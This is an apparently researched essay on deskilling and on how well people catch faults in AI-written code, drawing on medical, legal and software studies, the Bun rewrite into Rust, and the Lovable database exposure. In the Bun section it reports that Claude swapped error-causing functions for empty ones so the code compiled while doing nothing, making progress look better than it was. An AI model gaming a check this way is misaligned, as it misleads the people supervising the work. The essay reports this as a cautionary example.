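The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had already done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their centers then introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The system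 was available only on some days, so the researchers could look at the examinations that the doctors still did without it.

In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the drop a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

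*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects several objections from critics. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. If the second group was healthier, the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. No centers went without AI over the same months for comparison, so the season or some other change could also have contributed to the fall.

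The study also included only 19 doctors, so even with 1,443 examinations, a few doctors performing worse than usual in the spring could have moved the average. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. The critics think that is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That's a fair point, but advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline in finding them.

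Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of ability. Three months is a short time to forget something one has done 2,000 times. The study suggests that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without AI (quoted in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). That would be a lapse of attention, which a hospital might correct with a reminder or a second person checking, whereas a lost skill needs retraining.

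### How much of this applies to programming

The Polish doctors still did every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out, much like a programmer who reads every change while an AI reviewer flags likely faults. If the result holds, that programmer may search less carefully when the AI reviewer is off, even though he has kept practicing. The problem could then affect people who keep doing the work as well as the operators Bainbridge worried about, who stop doing it.

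Programmers whose agents write all their code give up far more practice than those doctors did, which is a reason to expect a bigger loss of skill. But programmers can stop, reread a line and run the program again, while a doctor has to spot a growth as it passes across the screen, so the loss could also be smaller. The study is a reason to take skill loss in programmers seriously, but it is a poor basis for estimating its size.

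Studies of other professions disagree. The one with the strongest design is an experiment by Autor and colleagues with practicing patent lawyers, which Yao describes. Some of the lawyers worked with AI for three months, and the researchers then compared them with a control group on a task done without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them had either poor or good scores. Using AI seems to have taught the senior lawyers something, as it did the call-center workers.

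Accountants fared worse than the lawyers, but over a much longer time. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. By the time the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Both results can be right, because the lawyers kept drafting with AI's help, while the accounting software did whole tasks by itself. An AI agent that edits code, tests it and submits the change is more like the accounting software.

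*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If programmers are like pilots, a programmer who remembers every detail of a language could still have become worse at debugging. Malouf had the opposite experience. He forgot how to write the code but felt that he still understood the architecture. Nobody has tested which pattern is more common among programmers, and a test that only asks people to write code from memory would miss the kind of loss found in pilots.

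### Fewer juniors, and later fewer seniors

An occupation can lose a skill even if none of its members do, because people retire and the skill is lost if no one has trained their replacements. A Hacker News commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* called this a Catch-22, because using AI well requires experience that engineers used to gain by doing work that AI now does.

Employers have some reason to let this happen. Suppose a junior developer costs the shop $100,000 a year, including the time a senior colleague spends helping her, and makes simple changes worth $90,000. Training her costs the shop a net $10,000 a year. If an agent can make the same changes for $5,000, her work is worth at most $5,000 to the shop, and the net cost of training her rises to at least $95,000 a year, or $285,000 over three years.

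By then she is a capable engineer whom other companies want to hire. The shop has to pay her the going rate or lose her, so it recovers little of what it spent. Most of the benefit goes to her, her later employers and their customers. Each company would do better to let the others train juniors and hire them afterwards, but if they all do this there will be nobody to hire. The shop saves money this year, while other people bear most of the cost years later.

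This problem is older than AI, and companies trained juniors anyway, partly because the juniors' simple work paid for most of the training. Agents have changed that, but the shop still benefits when a junior learns its own program, including why the website and the phone app calculate totals separately. Rivals won't pay for that knowledge, so the shop can keep more of its value. Juniors could also bear more of the cost themselves by accepting lower pay or studying for longer, though many couldn't afford to.

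Employment figures are consistent with the argument, but also with other explanations. Michels and colleagues cite payroll data ending in September 2025, when employment of young software developers was about 20% below its late-2022 peak. They also warn that having fewer junior developers now will mean fewer senior developers later.

The timing makes it hard to isolate AI as the cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March of that year. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay people to build software that won't earn money for several years. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to lay people off, so part of the decline was a return to normal. AI coding tools were still weak in early 2023, so they probably didn't cause the first part of the decline. Rates began to fall in September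 2024, and employment was still low a year later. This is weak evidence that interest rates aren't the whole explanation, though rates were still far above their level during the boom.

The decline among young developers could result from a hiring freeze for any reason, because existing employees get older and nobody replaces them in the youngest age group. An age group that spans four years would be empty after a four-year freeze, even if no company dismissed anyone. Better evidence of AI's role would compare entry-level hiring for jobs that AI can do with entry-level hiring for jobs that it can't, within the same companies.

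Company announcements aren't conclusive evidence either. Srinivasa Desikan notes that nearly every major technology chief executive has announced a restructuring related to AI. An executive who hired too many people in 2021 would probably rather attribute a restructuring to AI than admit that mistake to investors.

If AI does turn out to be the reason companies are dropping junior programmers and keeping senior ones, those companies are still paying for experience, so the remaining jobs would require more skill than before, at least for now. This differs from deskilling in the sense of a job coming to need less skill, and it makes the shortage of trained people more serious.

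How serious it is to stop training junior programmers depends on how good AI agents become. If agents need hardly any supervision by the mid-2030s, companies that stopped training juniors will have saved a lot of money and lost little. If agents still need people who can find hidden defects, companies will have to compete for programmers who learned before hiring fell, and training more will take years.

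## How well programmers find errors in code written by AI

Programmers who can find hidden defects are worth competing to hire only if they find enough of them. The number they need to find depends on how many defects the team can tolerate and how often its AI agents are wrong.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of faulty changes they accept, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound changes they reject.

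Suppose an agent submits 100 changes to the shop's program and 20 of them are faulty. The reviewer catches half of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. He therefore accepts 72 sound changes and 10 faulty ones, so 12% of the accepted changes are faulty, compared with 20% if all the changes had been accepted without review.

Now suppose a better agent gets only 5 changes in 100 wrong, and the reviewer is exactly as good as before. Of 200 changes, 10 are faulty. The reviewer catches 5 and also rejects 19 of the 190 sound changes. Only about 3% of the changes he accepts are now faulty, but 19 of his 24 rejections, nearly 80%, are mistaken.

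In general, if *p* is the share of changes that are faulty, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

```
faulty share of accepted changes = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)·(1 − f)]
```

A team can use this formula to decide what it means by "reliably". Suppose the team wants no more than 1% of accepted changes to be faulty, and the false alarm rate stays at 10%. The reviewer then has to catch about 96% of the first agent's faults, but only 83% of the better agent's.

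The better agent makes the reviewer's job more discouraging, though. He used to catch one fault in every ten changes he read, and now he catches one in every forty. When he objects, someone usually investigates and finds nothing wrong. He will be tempted to object only when he is very sure, which reduces false alarms but lets more real faults through. Bainbridge's plant operators had much the same problem with displays on which little happened. Reading code is also hard work, and according to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), developers tend to avoid trying to understand code when their priority is to finish a task.

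### Experiments on judging code

The 50% and 10% in this example are invented. Several experiments give evidence about the real rates, mostly using short pieces of code.

In late 2024, Zi, Li and colleagues ran one of the most detailed experiments on beginners, reported in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025). They recruited 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. Each student worked on five short Python functions written by Code Llama, an AI model that was already dated. In half of the 160 tasks, the function didn't do what its description asked. The model had made these errors itself.

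For each function, the students first read the description and worked out what a correct function would return for three inputs. Then they read the code and worked out what it would actually return. They got all three answers right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. They did significantly worse when the function was faulty.

One function was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cat" and "dog" should become "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed every word again after sorting and returned "dog" and "cat". A student who knows what the function is for and sees "reverse" and "sort" in its comments can easily answer "god" and "tac" without following the code to the end. Students often made this kind of mistake, even though the researchers had told them that the code might contain bugs. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave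 the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else.

The 32.5% doesn't measure how often students detected errors, because nobody asked them to accept or reject the code. Half of the students (16) described cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return, and ten of those 16 could point to exactly where it departed from the description. More than half of the students encountered Python features they had never learned. A professional would know these features, so the results may not generalize well to professionals.

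Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, came closer to measuring misses and false alarms. They asked 385 people to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision, a small edit suggested in reply to a reviewer's comment. Only some of the revisions were correct. The researchers also varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

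Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Changes may get larger when teams use agents, as they did at the company that doubled its pull requests. Larger changes aren't always more complex, but if they were at that company, its reviewers probably missed a larger share of errors than before.

The label had no detectable effect on people's decisions. But in an earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair AI-written code and told only some of them where it came from. The students who knew searched and verified more and made better repairs, but had a higher mental workload, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict. Repairing code takes longer than accepting or rejecting an edit, so extra care has more opportunity to make a difference. Developers may also have become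 so used to AI-written code by 2026 that they no longer learn much from a label.

An experiment at Microsoft supports the second explanation. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs each. For each engineer, the researchers chose at random which pieces came with a note that the author had used AI. Nearly 98% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the note had no detectable effect on how they rated the code or its author. But they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author appeared to be junior.

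Butler and colleagues measured opinions of the code and counted comments, but did not report how many planted bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers started requiring at least one. The engineers who left none may have seen the bugs but not bothered to write them down, since they had no stake in the code.

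There is little evidence that experienced reviewers do much better. At Microsoft, senior reviewers were no less biased against junior authors than other reviewers were. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, found that comments in AI-written code affected how much of it programmers adopted, whatever their level of expertise. Both results concern what sways reviewers, and an expert who is easily swayed might still find more faults than a beginner. None of these experiments measured how many faults professionals miss in a complete change from a current agent, which may touch several files.

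### Security and overconfidence

In the best-known experiment on people's judgment of AI-written code, Perry and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, reports that participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

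The participants wrote programs with the assistant's help rather than reviewing finished changes, so the result reflects both the assistant's insecure suggestions and people's failure to notice them. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the assistants of 2022 were very different from today's agents. It also didn't hold in a study of student programmers described in *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), where AI assistance introduced some vulnerabilities but had only a small effect on security overall.

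Later research has mostly tested the code itself, without human participants. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, tested seven popular models and found vulnerabilities in code from all of them. Most of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. *Beyond Passing Tests* also describes BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks AI-written server programs. The attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. In SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents, most of the working solutions were insecure even when the request contained a hint about the vulnerability.

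A programmer who only checks that the code works would accept all of those insecure programs. The benchmarks can't show how often programmers do this, or whether they are still as overconfident as Perry's participants. To find out, researchers would have to repeat that experiment with current agents and ask participants to rate the security of each change before approving it.

### Why AI-written code may be hard to review

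AI-written code may be harder to check than a colleague's because it looks right even when it is wrong. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that people make mistakes for reasons such as lapses, overload or misunderstanding, and that a reviewer can often spot the resulting fault by thinking about the problem differently from the author. For example, a tired programmer might rename a variable in one place and forget another, leaving a mismatch that reveals the mistake. Spinellis thinks a model's mistakes look plausible and give reviewers fewer such clues.

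Researchers have tested this explanation only indirectly. Li and colleagues gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without AI-written comments, then measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments affected the resemblance even though they don't change what a program does, which suggests that presentation affects what programmers adopt. But good comments also help people understand code, and the experiment didn't show that comments led anyone to accept a fault. Zi and colleagues found no clear effect of comments on how well students predicted the code's output, although with 32 students they could have missed one. A direct test would put the same fault into a polished program and an untidy one, and count how many reviewers miss it in each. Singh and colleagues' participants missed more faults when the code was complex and presumably harder to read,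 which points to a different problem.

Another explanation is that AI makes different mistakes from people, so reviewers look in the wrong places. In interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), eight of 20 developers believed that many faults in AI-written code resemble human ones, though nearly all 20 said that some bugs are specific to AI. Three compared the faults to a junior developer's.

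*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that earlier studies most often reported functional and stability bugs and attributed many of them to hallucination, in which a model makes something up. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that pull requests written partly by AI had about 75% more logic and correctness problems than others, and that errors in business rules, like the discount threshold, were more than twice as common. Those figures come from a company that sells AI code review and benefits from alarming numbers.

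Even if AI faults differ from human ones, they aren't necessarily harder to find. A call to a function that doesn't exist will usually make the program fail the first time somebody runs that line, while a plausible but wrong refund rule could go unnoticed for months. Testing this explanation would require comparing how often programmers miss typical AI faults and typical human faults in similar code, and none of these sources did so.

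Reviewers at one large technology company notice a lot of problems in AI-written code, according to a year-long study of 3.52 million changes to C++ programs, described by the trade publication LeadDev. AI-written changes attracted 1.92 times as many blocking threads as other changes. These are discussions that reviewers want settled before a change goes in. The main cause was that the AI lacked context about the company's existing code, much as an agent might add the discount to the website without knowing that the phone app calculates totals separately. These figures can't show how many faults the reviewers missed, since more objections could mean more faults, more careful reviewers or both.

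A reviewer of AI-written code hasn't worked through the reasoning behind it. The same is true when he reviews a colleague's code, but a colleague can usually explain why she did something and may remember an alternative that failed. An agent can also produce an explanation, but the reviewer has to check that too.

This explanation has the best experimental support, although the experiments concerned people's own programs. Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired a program better if they had first had to explain the AI's code, and the students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment knew less about their own code. If people understand little of a program they have just built, they may well understand even less of a change made by someone else's agent. But a reviewer who expects to approve or reject a change has more reason to study it than those students had to study their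 code.

### What professionals say they do

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 were working in their own area of expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. They read the changed lines, ran tests, used debuggers and tried the program by hand. Some told the agent to fix what they didn't like, while others edited the code themselves.

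The other four had unfamiliar tasks. One wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing program. The other three let the agent write the code and didn't necessarily read it. They watched the agent's decisions and what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. So some experienced programmers working outside their own field relied on the program's behavior, as the shop owner does when filling a basket to see the total, but with more skepticism and better tools.

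These developers may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching them, and the study didn't measure whether their checks caught the agents' mistakes. The survey respondents were active on AI-related projects on GitHub. On average, they said they felt the need to change the agent's code about half the time.

A larger survey suggests that reviewers are warier of AI-written changes than of human ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, put matched questions about both to 239 practitioners in 31 countries:

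| Answer | Human-written pull requests | AI-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would usually approve after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing because it was unclear who was responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

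For the discount rule, reasoning through the critical cases means asking what happens at exactly $100. The respondents relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, which makes sense if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that misread "$100 or more" as "more than $100" could easily write a test that checks for full price at $100.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar survey about code changes that had already passed a project's automatic checks. Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones. The difference was largest for refactoring, which should leave a program's behavior unchanged. In that category, 146 people rated the AI's change lower than a person's, and 21 rated it higher. Questions about human changes always came first, and the questions about AI changes mentioned human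 explanations, so the true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller. The survey showed no difference in wariness between more and less experienced reviewers.

The surveys are hard to reconcile with the experiments, where labeling code as AI-written made no detectable difference to what Singh's participants accepted or how Microsoft's engineers rated it. Asking people to compare AI with human authors can prompt them to report a difference. But the experiments also had a weakness, since nobody would have to maintain the code afterwards. A reviewer who will be on call when a real payment system fails has more reason to worry about who wrote a change.

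### What review records show

Project records show what reviewers did, though researchers can interpret them differently. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from AI agents and people in the same GitHub projects. Among the pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 8% of those from agents and 25% of those from people. AI tools took part in reviewing the rest.

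People took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans', counting those that nobody reviewed. They more often reviewed the agents' work together with AI tools. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on the humans'. The records therefore count some instructions to AI tools as human review.

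Developers review agents' work more often than they did when agents first appeared. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share was about 14%, roughly the same as for human pull requests. But in 40% of cases, only the developer who had asked for the agent's work examined it, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

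In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes halved. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

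Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back their comments most. That argument is weak because better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who sees fewer faults will approve more and comment less. Updates to the agents during those months may have improved the code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. Their results and those of Agarwal and colleagues can both be true, because a team can start reviewing every change while giving each one less thought.

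Reviewers' comments have also become rarer in AI research and development projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which found the median gap of 8.1 percentage points in human review rates between AI-assisted and other changes, also counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for AI-assisted changes had fallen to 36% of its level in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The rate for changes with no detectable AI use had fallen to 46%, though some of those changes probably involved AI that left no trace.

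Reviewers may not be writing fewer comments overall. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor nearly tripled, and the same number of comments on three times as much code would reduce the rate to about a third. The figures are consistent with reviewers putting a similar effort into checking more code. That would be worrying if each line still needs as much attention as it used to, but less so if much of the extra code is routine. Accounts that submitted hundreds of pull requests a quarter, often using automation, got far less attention, with people commenting on specific lines in only 3% to 7% of their pull requests.

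The same paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work.

A team can't calculate its reviewers' miss rate from records of approvals and comments, because nobody knows how many faults were there to find. It could measure the rate by planting known faults in some agent pull requests and, before the next release, removing any that reviewers missed. It would need to plant quite a few, because if reviewers caught 10 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones the team's agents make, including defects that nobody has noticed yet.

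## Judging a program by what it does instead of reading it

A reviewer who misses a fault when reading a change may still catch it by running the program, and the shop owner can run it too. Premise 3 of the argument is that catching errors takes an understanding of code. If running the program were enough to find the errors that matter, that premise would be false, and the owner could supervise an agent without learning to program.

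People who vibe code already judge programs by what they do instead of reading them. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) models the vibe coder as someone who looks at an output, accepts or rejects it, and gives feedback. They can judge only the output, and a program does a good deal that its user never sees.

### What ordinary use reveals

The owner notices at once if a product photo covers the checkout button. She can place an order to learn whether the search box, the payment form and the confirmation email work. She can also recompute results. For example, she can confirm with a calculator that 10% off $120 leaves $108, and her check of that total is as good as a programmer's.

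Other faults rarely show up in ordinary use:

| Kind of fault | Example in the shop | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | A customer can open a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address | Signing in as one customer and requesting another's order |
| Rare inputs | An order of exactly $100 gets no discount | An order of exactly $100 |
| Simultaneous users | Two people buy the last lamp in the same second and both pay | Sending two orders at the same moment |
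| Data loss | New orders vanish when the server restarts | Restarting it and looking for the orders |
| Scale | The product page is quick with 50 products and takes a minute with 50,000 | Loading 50,000 made-up products |
| Difficulty of later change | The website and the phone app calculate discounts separately | Reading the code, or trying to change the discount |

A person can find the first five without reading code, but someone has to think of each situation and set it up, perhaps by telling an agent to create the 50,000 products.

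Poor design is harder to catch by running the program because it mostly affects changes that nobody has made yet. In advice published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, a developer describes AI producing needlessly layered designs, a problem the developer recognized from decades of writing code. One warning sign the developer lists is that small fixes keep breaking something elsewhere. The owner could notice that without reading the code, but only after months of building on the design.

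### A discount that passes every ordinary trial

Suppose the agent has corrected the `>` in the discount rule. The owner tries baskets of $50, $99.99, $100 and $120, and every total is right. Her bank account receives the right amounts too. In simplified form, the new version works like this:

```
// in the customer's browser
total = subtotal
if (subtotal >= 100) total = subtotal * 0.90
send('/pay', { basket, total })

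// on the shop's server
charge(card, request.total)
```

The customer's browser calculates the total and sends it to the server, the computer that takes the payment. The server charges whatever amount it receives. The amount is correct as long as the browser runs the shop's code unchanged. But the browser is on the customer's machine, so a customer who knows how can alter the message. He can fill a basket with $120 of goods, send a total of $1 and pay $1.

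A tester can expose the defect by sending the server a $120 basket with a total of $1. A sound server would recalculate the total from its own prices and charge $108, or refuse the order. The owner could judge the result as easily as anyone. But to think of the test, she has to know that a web shop is two programs, that one of them runs on a machine the customer controls, and that a message to the server may not have come from the shop's own page. Running a shop doesn't teach people that, although a manager who has caught customers swapping price tags might grasp it quickly.

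A programmer who reads the code also needs to know how people attack web programs. Each line does exactly what it appears to do, so someone who traces the code perfectly but has never thought about dishonest customers would probably approve it. Knowing about such attacks matters more for catching this defect than being able to read JavaScript.

### What a hundred clean trials prove

Suppose the owner places 100 orders and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all orders goes wrong, the chance that *n* independent orders all go right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

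```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. After 100 clean trials, the bound is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, the owner would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Any lower rate is still plausible, so a shop with 10,000 orders a month could be getting as many as 300 wrong.

Random trials are slow to find rare faults. If one order in 500 comes to exactly $100, 100 random orders would miss the original `>` mistake 82% of the time, while a single order chosen to be exactly $100 would find it.

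The rule also requires trials that resemble what customers do. The owner orders from one computer, with a card that works, and probably picks the products she knows best. Her sample leaves out customers with foreign addresses or expired cards, however many orders she places.

Attackers are a more serious problem, because they choose their inputs. Suppose the shop has taken a million honest orders and charged every one correctly. Under the rule, the failure rate among honest orders is no more than about three in a million. But the first customer who sends a total of $1 still gets his goods for $1, and anyone he tells can do the same. Honest customers never send such a message, so their orders provide no evidence about how the shop handles one.

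More trials would at least tighten the bound for honest use. An agent could quickly put 30,000 baskets through the checkout, which would lower the bound to one in 10,000, but someone would then have to know the right total for each basket.

### Comparing a new program with an old one

People can check a new program by comparing its output with that of an older program they already trust. If the owner replaces her shop's software, an agent can run last year's orders through both versions and list every total that differs. If the new version also adds the discount, only the totals for orders of $100 or more should differ, each by exactly 10%. She can check that list without reading any code.

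Jarred Sumner relied on the same idea on a far larger scale in May 2026, when he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Bun runs JavaScript and gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and its Zig code was 535,496 lines long. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at the busiest times. It used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

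The team had written Bun's test suite in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. The tests run programs on Bun, so they work the same way whichever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 comparisons in 60,624 tests. In the first full automatic run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He had not removed or skipped any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running.

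He had reason to check, because an agent can meet a target without doing the job. At an earlier stage, he wanted the new code to compile without errors, and Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty ones. These compiled but did nothing, so someone who looked only at the falling error count would have thought the work was going well.

Sumner relied on much more than test results. He wrote the first version of Bun, he read a lot of the new code side by side with the old, and other copies of Claude reviewed every line. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, says that repeating this would also take an engineer who knows the program very well and an extremely robust test suite. So the port is good evidence that tests can do much of the checking for a very large program, but it gives little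 reason to think the person in charge doesn't need to understand code.

Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and has an interest in the port looking good. But others have been able to examine the result. In July the programmer Simon Willison looked inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had by then been shipping the port to users for about a month, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed.

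### Faults that the tests missed

By Sumner's count in July, the port had introduced 19 known faults, and the team had fixed them all. Anyone could see one of them, because a menu printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Others appeared only under unusual conditions. Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes. A temporary number that nobody had replaced cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit, which crashed Bun.

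Another fault appeared only in the release version that users receive, so a tester using the development version would not have seen it. The code did a piece of work inside a type of check that Rust keeps in development versions but drops from release versions. In the release version the work was therefore never done, and in some cases web pages stopped updating properly while a developer was editing them.

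Passing 60,624 tests doesn't establish a failure rate of less than one in 20,000 under the 3/*n* rule, because the tests aren't a random sample of what users do. Programmers wrote them to cover particular features and past faults.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, asked in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why the old code had been so full of bugs if the test suite it passed was good enough to check a million lines of new code. He is right that a program can pass the suite and still be incorrect. But Sumner was deciding whether to replace the old version, so he needed evidence that the new one was no worse, which is easier to get. The 19 faults show that the suite was incomplete even for that comparison.

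Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications on Bun, had run into two bugs in the old version. When a program read the same stored file repeatedly, the old version's memory use kept growing, passing 900 megabytes after about 96 readings. The port peaked at around 118 megabytes over 4,096 readings. The other bug appeared when Prisma paused an idle application and woke it later. Bun still treated its dead database connections as working, so new requests waited forever without any error message. This didn't happen with the port. Prisma's engineers could run both tests without deciding whether they trusted the translated code, but they knew what to test because they had seen these failures in their own service.

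Passing the tests took 11 days, and the first stable release came 14 weeks after that, on August 20. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a longtime user, complains about several missed release dates, starting with July 7. The August release also contained new features, so the delay doesn't measure how long the remaining checks took.

Later releases fixed more faults that a user would struggle to see. According to Sumner's notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), Bun had been checking a website's security certificate against a name that could come from an outsider's input, which he calls an insecure default. He doesn't attribute this to the port. Version 1.4.1 also introduced a bug in Bun's tool for packaging programs. Dylan Conway (2026) explains in *Bun v1.4.2* that the tool could give two variables the same name, so the packaged program might run normally but compute wrong values.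 The team added a test for this bug when they fixed it. Test suites often grow this way, so they are best at catching faults that someone has already run into.

The Bun team has two ways of looking for faults that nobody has reported. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checking for crashes. By July, 100 billion runs of the parts of Bun that read code and data files had led to about 15 pull requests. Fuzzing needs no trusted reference because a crash is plainly wrong, but it can miss faults that make a program return the wrong answer without crashing.

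The other is direct comparison with a trusted program. In October the team released its own port of TypeScript's type checker, which finds mistakes such as text where a number belongs. The port passed all 51,210 of TypeScript's official tests, but the team didn't consider that enough (Sumner, *Bun v1.4.3*, 2026). So it deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and ran both the original checker and the port on each. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code. The original checker supplied the right errors, so nobody had to work them out.

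### Databases that strangers could read

Most new apps have no older version to compare against. The builder tries the app, likes what it does and publishes it. In two well-documented cases, trying the app missed the same kind of defect.

The app builder Lovable typically makes apps that run mostly in the visitor's browser and fetch data straight from an online database, so the browser has to hold a key to the database. This is safe if the database also has rules, called row-level security, about which rows each person may read or change. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer reports that on March 20, 2025, he and others found that many Lovable apps lacked adequate rules. An attacker could ignore the app's pages and send requests directly to the database.

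*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 because strangers could read or write to any table without signing in. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025) reports that more than 170 apps had exposed data.

A builder who tested such an app would have seen nothing wrong. Whichever customer she signed in as, she would have seen only that customer's orders, because the pages requested only those rows. Nothing on screen would have shown her that the database would return every customer's orders if requested.

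Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their app. That may be a sound reading of its terms, but it leaves security to people who chose Lovable because they didn't want to deal with code, many of whom had probably never heard of row-level security.

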